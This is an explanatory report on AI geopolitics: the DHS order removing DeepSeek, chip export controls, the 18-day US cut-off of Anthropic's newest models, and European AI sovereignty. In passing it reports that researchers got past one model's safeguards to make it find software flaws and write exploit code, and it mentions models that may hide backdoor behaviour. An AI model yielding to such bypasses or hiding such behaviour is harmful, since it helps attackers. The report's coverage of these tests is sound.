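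An agency that wants to keep a product can request an exception. The request must name the product, explain why the agency needs it, such as for work essential to its mission, and propose other ways to reduce the risk (ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026)). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of DHS, decides on these requests, which are due within 60 days of the order. If the 60 days began on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice. Agencies presumably received the order in July, but a contractor that first read about it in October would have been too late to ask its customer to request an exception. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice leaves open whether DHS counts from publication instead.

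The order probably changed less than its wording suggests. The Pentagon's network agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and several states also restricted it, according to NDTV Profit. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

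Washington has been slower to take measures that would hurt DeepSeek more. An interagency committee approved adding the company to the Commerce Department's Entity List in 2025, but the administration had not done so by June 2026 because it wanted to avoid more tension with Beijing, according to Aaj TV's *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026), a Reuters report. In February, the administration had reportedly shelved a ban on China Telecom's American business before a planned meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping (*Chinese Company Names Suddenly 'Withdrawn' From Federal US Government List* (2026)). Diplomacy might also explain why DHS waited almost three months to publish the DeepSeek order, though there is no direct evidence.

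### The hosted service and the local model

An agency can run DeepSeek's models itself or rent them from an American cloud company, without using DeepSeek's app or website. Most of the reasons DHS gave would then no longer apply.

| Reason in the order | DeepSeek's app or website | DeepSeek's model on an agency's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and other data go to servers in China, where the state can demand access | Yes | No, if the agency blocks outside connections |
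| Creating an account gives DeepSeek personal data and lets it track users | Yes | No, because there is no account |
| The iPhone app has critical security flaws | Yes, for the app | No |
| The model may contain malware or other weaknesses | Yes | Yes |
| The model may give inaccurate, biased or harmful answers | Yes | Yes |

The last reason, from MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*, applies to every AI model to some extent. CyberScoop makes the same point about the order's privacy concerns.

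The claim about malware matters most for local use, but DHS supported it poorly. In the passage TechRadar quotes, DHS follows the claim with research on the iPhone app, and bad code in an app does not show that the model is unsafe. A model's parameters do nothing by themselves, though some file formats can run a hidden program when opened. An agency can avoid this by using a format that stores only the parameters. It cannot so easily rule out hidden behaviour in the model, such as writing flawed code in certain situations. The American government's tests, which found DeepSeek's models much easier to hijack than American ones, would have been better support for restricting local use.

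The order's reasons therefore justify banning the app and website but only weakly support banning every local copy. A DeepSeek model running on a disconnected computer to summarise public reports can do very little harm. DHS might still prefer one simple rule, because it would be hard to check how each of thousands of contractors had installed the model, and agencies have other models to choose from. But the rule also seems to cover products that reduce the risk, such as the version of R1 that the American company Perplexity published in February 2025 after retraining it to answer questions on subjects that China censors.

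An agency could also comply by switching to another Chinese model. CyberScoop notes that DeepSeek is the only Chinese developer in the order, although American officials have similar worries about Moonshot AI and Alibaba. In September 2026, American security agencies accused all three, along with three other Chinese companies, of large-scale distillation of American models. Bot Mutiny observes that DHS did not cite this accusation in the order. Distillation may harm American developers, but it does not endanger an agency that uses the resulting model, so the accusation would have been a reason to punish DeepSeek rather than to distrust its product.

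China objected much as it had over Huawei. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and politicising trade and technology. The commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" if it substantively harmed China's interests, according to Global Times. Ma Jihua, an analyst the newspaper interviewed, said the order would hardly slow the spread of Chinese open-weight models outside the government. That is more convincing than his prediction of much higher AI costs for American agencies, which is unlikely if most of them had already blocked DeepSeek.

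American companies use Chinese models a great deal. Every week since early February 2026, Chinese models have handled more than 30 percent of the text that American companies process through OpenRouter, according to CNBC figures cited by Global Times. OpenRouter lets developers switch between many companies' models, so its customers are probably more sensitive to price than most businesses. Many of them may also use Chinese models hosted in American data centres, in which case their data does not go to DeepSeek.

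### How other governments treated DeepSeek

Most of the other restrictions came within weeks of R1's release in January 2025.

| Country | Date | Who acted | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January 2025 | Data protection authority | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data |
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025 | Digital affairs ministry | Barred government agencies and critical infrastructure from using it |
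| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Home affairs department | Ordered federal bodies to remove it from their systems |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Individual ministries and the privacy regulator | Blocked it on ministry computers and suspended new downloads of the app |
| Germany | 27 June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner | Reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal |

Italy and Germany relied on European privacy law, which protects all users but does not prevent anyone from running the model locally. The Italian authority had asked DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, a response the authority found completely insufficient. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, said DeepSeek had not shown that data sent to China were as well protected as European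 law requires. She left Apple and Google to decide whether to remove the app.

Taiwan and Australia restricted DeepSeek for security reasons, but only in public bodies and, in Taiwan, critical infrastructure. Taiwan's ministry warned that data would cross the border and leak, a more serious danger for a government whose territory China claims. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the decision did not depend on DeepSeek's nationality, whereas the Huawei decision was about the foreign government's power over the supplier. This difference matters only if Australia would readmit a safer DeepSeek, because a company can fix a security flaw but cannot change Chinese intelligence law.

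South Korea used both approaches. The foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers, according to The Korea Times. Separately, the privacy regulator found that the app had sent users' prompts, without the users' consent, to a Chinese company affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek stopped this and changed its privacy policy, and the app returned to South Korean app stores on 28 April 2025. The regulator obtained these improvements within about ten weeks, but the ministries still had reason for caution because DeepSeek still answers to the Chinese government.

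These governments agreed more quickly on DeepSeek than they had on Huawei, presumably because there was little to replace and an office can block a website in an afternoon. None of the five imposed a general ban on running DeepSeek's models privately, which would be very hard to enforce.

### China's exclusion of foreign suppliers

China was restricting foreign software before the United States acted against Kaspersky. In August 2014 its government procurement office dropped Kaspersky and the American company Symantec from its list of approved antivirus suppliers, leaving only Chinese ones. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, because the software might collect confidential information and send it abroad. This fear is as reasonable as the American one, since antivirus software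 needs the same access to a computer in either country.

China's rules extend beyond security software. A confidential 2022 instruction, which The Wall Street Journal described in 2024, required state-owned companies in finance, energy and other industries to replace foreign office and business software by 2027. Purchasing guidelines from December 2023 steer government offices away from Intel and AMD processors and Microsoft's Windows towards an approved list of mostly Chinese products. In 2021, four years before the American rule on Chinese cars, China kept Teslas out of military compounds because their cameras could be used for spying.

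The case against Micron, an American maker of memory chips, is much less convincing. In May 2023 China's internet regulator announced that Micron's products had "relatively serious" security problems and told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. It published no details. A memory chip holds data but has no internet connection, so it would be hard to use for spying. The decision came seven months after the United States had sharply restricted chip sales to China, and Chinese buyers could get similar memory from South Korea or Chinese factories. The ban was more likely retaliation that would do China little harm than a response to any particular flaw. Micron never recovered the business, and Reuters reported in October 2025 that it planned to stop supplying chips for servers in Chinese data centres.

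Beijing had stronger reasons to worry about AI chips. American lawmakers had proposed requiring exported chips to report their location, and in July 2025 the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that there were any. The more obvious danger was that the United States would cut off supply, because its export rules had already stopped several of Nvidia's chips from reaching China. In November 2025 Reuters reported that China had told data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them.

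This rule also helps Huawei and other Chinese chip makers, just as the American drone ban helps American drone makers. But it hurts China more than the DeepSeek order hurts the United States. American agencies can replace DeepSeek with models that are at least as good, while the Chinese data centres have to use chips slower than Nvidia's best.

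## Do the leading states sell their AI or withhold it?

For much of 2026, the American government was willing to let China buy more AI chips than the Chinese government would let in. American officials had restricted such sales for the previous three years, and they tightened the rules again in November 2026. These reversals stem from a disagreement about how valuable a lead in AI is.

### Two policies and the beliefs behind them

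A leading state that sells its AI gains money and influence but spreads the capability to other countries. Withholding it slows rivals but gives them a reason to build substitutes. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) describes how this happens: a shortage exposes the gap between a country's needs and its capacity, the government invests to close it, and the new capacity arrives after a delay. The paper's model has no numbers yet.

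Suppose a rival would buy 100 units of computing power a year if it could. Under a ban, it makes 20 units in the first year and raises its output by 60 percent a year. By the fifth year it makes 131 units, more than it would have bought, but its total stock stays smaller than it would have been without the ban until the seventh year. The ban is a good policy if the contest ends within about six years, and probably a bad one if it goes on for twenty. If the rival would have built up its own industry even while buying, the leader loses little from the ban except sales.

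Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". That goal makes most sense if a short lead can become decisive. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology, while withholding the best three grades. He was assuming that market share matters more than a few months' lead and that customers would find it hard to switch suppliers.

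### American policy from 2022 to early 2026

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia designed slower chips for Chinese customers, and BIS restricted those a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

In its last days, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Its "diffusion rule" of January 2025 let 18 close allies buy freely, kept the ban on China and other countries under an American arms embargo, and set quotas for nearly all other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India. The aim was to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that the quotas would push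 countries towards Chinese suppliers. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025). It later drafted its own rule, which would have required American approval for chip exports to any country, but withdrew the draft in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

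In July 2025 Trump ordered a programme to export complete American AI systems. Groups of companies offer chips, models, security and applications as a single package, and the government helps with loans and diplomacy. A package is easier to install than separate parts for a country with few AI engineers, but it also makes the country more dependent on its suppliers. A government that buys only chips can run anyone's models on them, while one that buys the whole package may have to replace most of it to switch suppliers.

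In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, which is two generations behind its best chips, to approved Chinese customers. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) set the conditions in January. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, the buyer must keep unauthorised users from renting them, and the seller must certify that no American customer will wait longer as a result. China may receive at most half as many units of each product as American customers do. The government also collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States on their way to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, said the sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

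Far fewer chips reached China than Washington approved.

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington approved for Chinese companies, December 2025 to May 2026 | Nearly 900,000 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission | About 600,000 |
| H200s that Beijing might approve in total, according to a July report | Under 200,000 |
| H200s that each of several large internet companies received in recent months | About 10,000 |

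The first figure comes from a congressional committee, as reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). The others come from CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which relies mostly on unnamed sources. For the quarter to late October, Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China from the chip family that includes the H200. At roughly $27,000 each, a price Reuters reported in late 2025, that would be about 90,000 chips.

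On 17 November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping AI chips to China and had included no further shipments in its forecast, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### The tightening of November 2026

A day earlier, the Commerce Department had released a rule to restrict Chinese companies from renting Nvidia's processors in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, which lets them use the chips without importing them. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres already above it have 90 days to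 get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer is American, and formally abolishes most of the diffusion rule, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

The threshold looks odd beside the 900,000 chips that the same government had approved for sale to Chinese companies. One explanation is that a rented data centre may contain Nvidia's newest chips, which Washington has never let China buy. Another is that officials disagree. According to the BIS announcement, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign of a split. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing was not an export, and had supported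 a bill to give it power over such rentals. Both actions could help anyone who challenges the rule in court.

China called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

Congress wants to go further and is moving towards Sullivan's position. By 3 December its leaders had agreed to attach three bills, none yet law, to the annual defence act, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. The bills would let Congress block advanced chip sales to countries such as China, require chips to report their location, and press allies to stop servicing China's chipmaking machines. They gained support after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, conceded to Congress that some of its chips had been diverted to China, but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law. Trump,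 however, has kept part of Lutnick's position. He has suggested selling China the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

### Did the controls slow China or strengthen Huawei?

The best evidence that the controls hurt comes from chip buyers in China. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in China, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to CNA. Buyers would be unlikely to pay that much if Chinese chips were nearly as good. But American policy is only partly responsible for the price, because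 Beijing also limits imports.

Huawei has also struggled to make enough chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. An H200 has about a third more computing power than Huawei's best chip at the time, according to published specifications. If Kessler was right, the H200s in Hong Kong have about four times the computing power of Huawei's 2025 output. Some analysts put that output much higher, partly because Huawei had stockpiled processors that TSMC unknowingly made for it through another company. If they are right, some of Huawei's apparent success came from evading the controls.

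Critics of the controls point to Huawei's gains. Huang said in May 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95 to 50 percent in four years. Chinese money that once funded Nvidia's research now funds Huawei's, and programmers who used to write for Nvidia's chips are learning to write for Huawei's. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article largely sympathetic to tighter rules, concedes that shutting Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market. The controls also haven't stopped Chinese developers from staying within months of the American frontier.

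The argument that export controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market is weaker than it was, because Beijing now protects that market itself by excluding foreign chips from state-funded data centres and holding up H200s that Washington has approved. China has also subsidised its chip industry heavily since 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, so selling freely would probably not have prevented Huawei's rise. Private Chinese companies also still want American chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia chip that needs no exemption, worth over $35 billion at list prices, according to Reuters figures cited by CNA.

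Controls on chipmaking machines have worked better than controls on chips. A ban on chips creates demand for Huawei's chips, but Huawei can meet less of it if Chinese factories can't buy the machines to make them. Without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, those factories have to make advanced chips by slower methods that produce more defective chips. The machine controls are far from complete, since ASML still sells older machines to China and expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from there.

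The small gap between American and Chinese models shows that the controls have not produced a decisive lead. They may still have had some effect, since nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if their developers had been able to buy chips freely. The controls also failed to stop a Chinese university with close ties to the army from buying H200s in October, although it was on an American blacklist, according to a Reuters report cited by The Straits Times.

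### Supply in return for alignment

The United States has also used chips to influence which side other countries choose. The clearest case is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that had close ties to Chinese businesses. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in December 2023 that the company could not work with both sides and was phasing out Chinese hardware. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 after the company agreed, in talks involving the US and Emirati governments, to remove Huawei's equipment.

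The rewards grew under Trump. During his visit in May 2025, the two countries announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The Commerce Department moved more slowly. In November 2025 it approved up to 35,000 advanced chips each for G42 and Humain, a Saudi state company.

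This was a good bargain for Washington because it got the Chinese equipment removed before most of the American chips arrived. But the bargain covered only one company. The Emirates' two main phone operators still use Huawei in their 5G networks, so the country has not switched entirely from Chinese to American suppliers.

Pax Silica offers members less. The State Department launched the initiative in December 2025 to build an AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres, that does not depend on China. Japan, South Korea and Britain were among the first members, and the Emirates and India joined early in 2026. The EU joined in late June, after France dropped its objections. *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) reports that the EU had received informal guarantees that it would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on ASML's machines. The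 EU had also asked for guaranteed access to American chips and models, but did not get even an informal promise. That same month, Washington briefly made Anthropic cut foreigners off from its best models.

So G42 got chips in return for giving up Chinese equipment, while the EU and Washington exchanged only general commitments. Reiners considers European fears of an American cut-off exaggerated, but argues that Washington should still guarantee access because it needs Europe's help to break China's hold on critical minerals. A binding guarantee would help sell American AI to wary governments. It would also reduce the leverage Washington gets from export controls, which may explain why the EU did not get one.

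### China's cheaper offer

Chinese developers give away much of what American companies sell. Open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI's Kimi perform comparably to American models at a much lower running cost, according to Reiners. In August 2025 China's State Council called for more support for open-source AI as part of a plan to spread AI through the economy. The companies also have commercial reasons to release their models openly. A developer short of chips can't serve the whole world from its own data centres, but it can publish a model and let users supply the hardware. American controls on chip exports may therefore have encouraged the open releases that now compete with American products.

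China can offer far fewer chips. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's AI processors, but her office withdrew the statement within about a day. BIS had warned that month that using Huawei's AI chips risked breaking American export rules. Kessler expected customers in China to take most or all of Huawei's output, which would have left few chips for export even without the warning.

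China gains in several ways when foreigners build on its models. Developers learn its tools and publish improvements that Chinese companies can copy. Some users later pay for Chinese cloud services. A free model also holds down the prices that American developers can charge, which leaves them less money for new data centres and makes it harder to turn an economic lead into a larger one. If future models run best on Huawei's chips, their users could buy those chips too. China may also gain political influence, since the models tend to repeat its official positions unless someone retrains them.

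Singapore was among the first countries to join Pax Silica. Yet AI Singapore, its state-funded research programme, chose Alibaba's Qwen in 2025 as the basis for a new model for Southeast Asian languages, after building an earlier version on Meta's Llama. China has little control over the copy AI Singapore already has, although it could stop Chinese companies from publishing newer models. Alibaba already keeps some of its strongest models closed.

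## Can a country depend on another country's AI?

AI Singapore has its own copy of Qwen, so it can keep running the model whatever Beijing decides. Customers of closed American models can lose access, as happened on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models.

### The eighteen-day cut-off

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. They were the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and refused most requests that might help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and only selected organisations could use it to find flaws in their own software.

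Howard Lutnick's letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a copy of a Bloomberg report. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

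Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic repeated the test, several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. If Anthropic is right, Washington was denying its allies an ability they could have got from a Chinese company.

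Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that the government had based the order on its own evaluation of the risk, according to S&P Global (2026). He said CAISI, the government's testing centre, was responsible for such evaluations. But Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without seeing the evaluation.

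On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, and on 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on procedures for these and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions. Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also stops more harmless requests.

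Some foreign users had to wait longer than American ones. Rose, Rinke and Payne report in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* that, before the order, Anthropic had let organisations in more than 15 countries, some of them in power and water supply, use Mythos to check their systems. As of 30 June, the company had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and was still discussing its foreign partners with the government.

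### A disputed legal basis

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using these powers against every foreigner.

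It is also doubtful that a person receives an export by sending a question to a model and reading the answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this an export stretches the rules considerably, because the user never sees the model's parameters or code. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. But the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States already exempt object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

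An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The weakness of the government's case is little comfort to foreign governments, because Anthropic obeyed the same evening and a court would probably have needed more than 18 days to settle the question.

### Kill switch or hasty reaction

Some European politicians saw the order as proof that Washington has a "kill switch" for their AI. In Euronews' *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026), Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, wrote that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires". Reiners, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), an American think tank, thinks officials reacted hastily to a reported security problem with the only tool they had. Reiners argues that the White House could coerce its allies, if it wanted to, without making its most profitable companies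 shut off their services.

The evidence favours Reiners on the motive. Lutnick demanded nothing from other governments, and his order cut off American customers too. Kessler said that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that this one had no interagency review. A planned attempt to pressure allies would presumably have involved the State Department.

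The order may also have had a domestic motive. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers saw it as further punishment for Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. However, OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month at the government's request, so Anthropic was not the only target.

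For a foreign customer, Washington's power to cut off access matters more than its motive for doing so. In 2019 Farrell and Newman found no American institution that could order internet companies to cut off another country. The Commerce Department has now done something very similar in one evening, without warning. Kessler told Congress that developers know his agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A hasty government may even be a worse risk than a calculating one, because staying on good terms with Washington doesn't protect a customer from a hasty decision.

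But the order was a mild test of dependence. Few customers can have built much around Fable 5 in three days, and they could go back to an older Claude model. Losing every American model after relying on them for five years would be far worse than losing one for 18 days. Still, some customers may not have known that the order affected them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a company's sales or programming software may send requests to a model that its staff never chose, especially if the software automatically adopts the newest one.

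### Asking Washington for guarantees

Three days after the order, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France, and discussed letting "trusted partners" use the most advanced American models. One diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies. If Washington approved companies one by one, an American official would decide whether a French hospital could use the models, whereas the French government could make that decision if Washington approved whole countries.

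President Macron called the American order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Newsday (2026). He warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched access on and off, and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed. The G7 leaders pledged closer coordination but left the scheme under discussion, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Reiners found that by October, American controls on frontier models had only tightened and the EU still had no guarantee of access.

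Even a signed guarantee might not have prevented the June order. Lutnick acted on national security grounds, and governments usually reserve the right to break trade commitments for that reason. A guarantee could still help if it required notice, because a customer with three months' warning can move its work to another model.

### What governments are buying and building

The EU was already trying to reduce its dependence. On 3 June, nine days before the order, the Commission proposed two draft laws, one on chips and one on cloud services and AI, along with plans for open-source software and energy. In the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026), Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said Europe could not depend on others for the technologies that keep hospitals and power grids running.

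Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €120 billion for chips, €200 billion for data centres by 2036, and €100 billion for cloud services, AI and very large AI computing centres. The European Commission hopes to attract most of this money from private investors. American companies hold about 70 percent of the European cloud and AI market, according to a Commission answer published by the European Parliament (2026). The Commission wants European cloud providers to double their share to 30 percent, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*, but foreign companies would still hold most of the market if they did.

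The Commission has also changed what it buys for itself. In April it chose four groups of companies to supply cloud services to EU institutions and rated each on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 2 means that the provider follows EU law without extra protective measures by the customer. Level 3 means that a foreign government or company cannot disrupt the service, and level 4 means that everything from chips to software is European. Three of the groups reached level 3, according to the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026). The fourth reached level 2. European companies operate its system, but it partly uses Google's technology.

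The contracts are worth up to €180 million over six years, according to Chronicle.lu (2026). That averages at most €30 million a year, which is too little to build an industry. A high rating also doesn't guarantee privacy, because a European provider with business abroad can still face foreign orders to hand over data. In 2024 a court in Ontario ordered OVHcloud, a French company that belongs to one of the winning groups, to hand over customer data stored in France, Britain and Australia, according to Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act*.

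Outside the EU, governments tend to combine foreign models with some support for their own developers. Britain signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and has also set up a £500 million fund for AI start-ups. The fund (roughly $670 million) could not pay for a single frontier model, since the largest training runs are approaching $1 billion each.

India approved about $1.25 billion for AI over five years in March 2024. A year later it chose the start-up Sarvam to build a national language model and gave it access to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. India will control the model but still need American hardware to train the next one. Japan has subsidised computing for its developers since 2024. Japanese media reported in December 2025 that the government planned to spend about 1 trillion yen ($6.5 billion) on domestic AI over five years. Both countries also use American models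 widely.

### Independence, indispensability or diversification

In *Preparing for geoeconomic fragmentation*, Lagarde names three ways for Europe to become less vulnerable. It can make critical technologies at home, become indispensable by being good at something others need, or buy from more suppliers.

Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the French AI developer Mistral, wants Europe to build its own models, not just applications that run on other people's. Many Europeans made a living from internet applications, but he wrote in Le Monde that the internet ran on open rules that nobody owned, whereas the owner of a closed model can raise the price, retire a version or cut off access. ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies* reports his prediction that without its own models, Europe would get only second-tier export versions. Mensch has a commercial interest in this argument because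 Mistral sells the alternative he recommends, but the June order supports his point about access.

Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary of state for economic affairs, takes the opposite view in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, calling a separate AI industry in every country "the surest way to stay a generation behind". He is probably right about most countries, which have too few chips and engineers to train a frontier model. Mistral itself claims only to have the best open-weight model from outside China. But Helberg represents the government that would keep the power to cut customers off, and Reiners points out that Helberg does not address why Europeans want an alternative.

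Others hope that Europe can become indispensable to American developers by giving them access to its factories and industrial data. Caffarra (2026), in *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, argues that this would weaken Europe. Bargaining power depends on what each side can do without the other. Once a manufacturer has built its production around one company's model and servers, it cannot easily leave, and the supplier can take most of the gains. She compares these manufacturers to European businesses that relied on American search engines and app stores and expected fair treatment.

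Companies enforce long-term contracts all the time, so Caffarra goes too far when she says they are almost never enforceable. But a contract written today cannot cover everything AI will do in ten years, and it does not bind the American government. Her argument also depends on the manufacturer having no alternative. If the manufacturer keeps its data in a form that other models can use, and can run an open-weight model in its own factory, it can threaten to leave its supplier.

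Europe has some leverage as a customer. Leading American technology companies earn about a quarter of their revenue there, according to figures that ECB President Christine Lagarde cited in The Brussels Times' *ECB chief warns shifting economy defies forecasts amid AI and trade turmoil*. That revenue gives the companies a strong reason to keep selling to Europe, but it restrains Washington less, because an official who orders a cut-off does not lose the revenue.

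In November 2025, Lagarde said that Europe should buy the most important parts of its AI from several sources so that losing one would not stop everything, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI delay may affect Europe's future, says ECB chief* (2025). An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine similarly advises organisations to keep using American technology but have tested alternatives.

### What European AI would cost

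Estimates of the cost of European AI range from less than €1 billion to several hundred billion, mainly because they are for different things.

| Aim | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Move sensitive public systems to sovereign clouds | €0.8 billion (Commission) | €4.4 billion (Commission) |
| Sovereign AI for the EU | Up to €18 billion (EU) | €115 billion over ten years (CCIA Europe) |
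| Triple data-centre capacity in five to seven years | About €200 billion (Commission) | €400 billion (Google Cloud) |

CCIA Europe, a trade body whose members are mostly American technology companies, commissioned the study behind the €115 billion figure. These companies would lose customers if Europe bought more of its own technology, so they benefit if sovereignty looks expensive. The €400 billion figure includes other digital infrastructure and comes from Google Cloud's *Europe Must Accelerate Cloud Investment to Unlock EUR1.2 Trillion in AI-Driven Growth* (2025), which also argues for keeping Europe open to foreign investors. The Commission has the opposite incentive, since low cost estimates make its draft laws easier to pass.

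Even €115 billion over ten years would be only about 0.06 percent of the EU's economic output, or €25 per resident, each year. It is harder to know whether the money would produce a model that people want to use. *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* (Vasques and Bertuzzi, 2026) reports Lagarde's warning that Europe's market is too fragmented to support its AI ambitions. RUSI's *Europe Means Business on Cloud and AI Sovereignty* adds that Europe also needs cheaper energy and better-connected capital markets.

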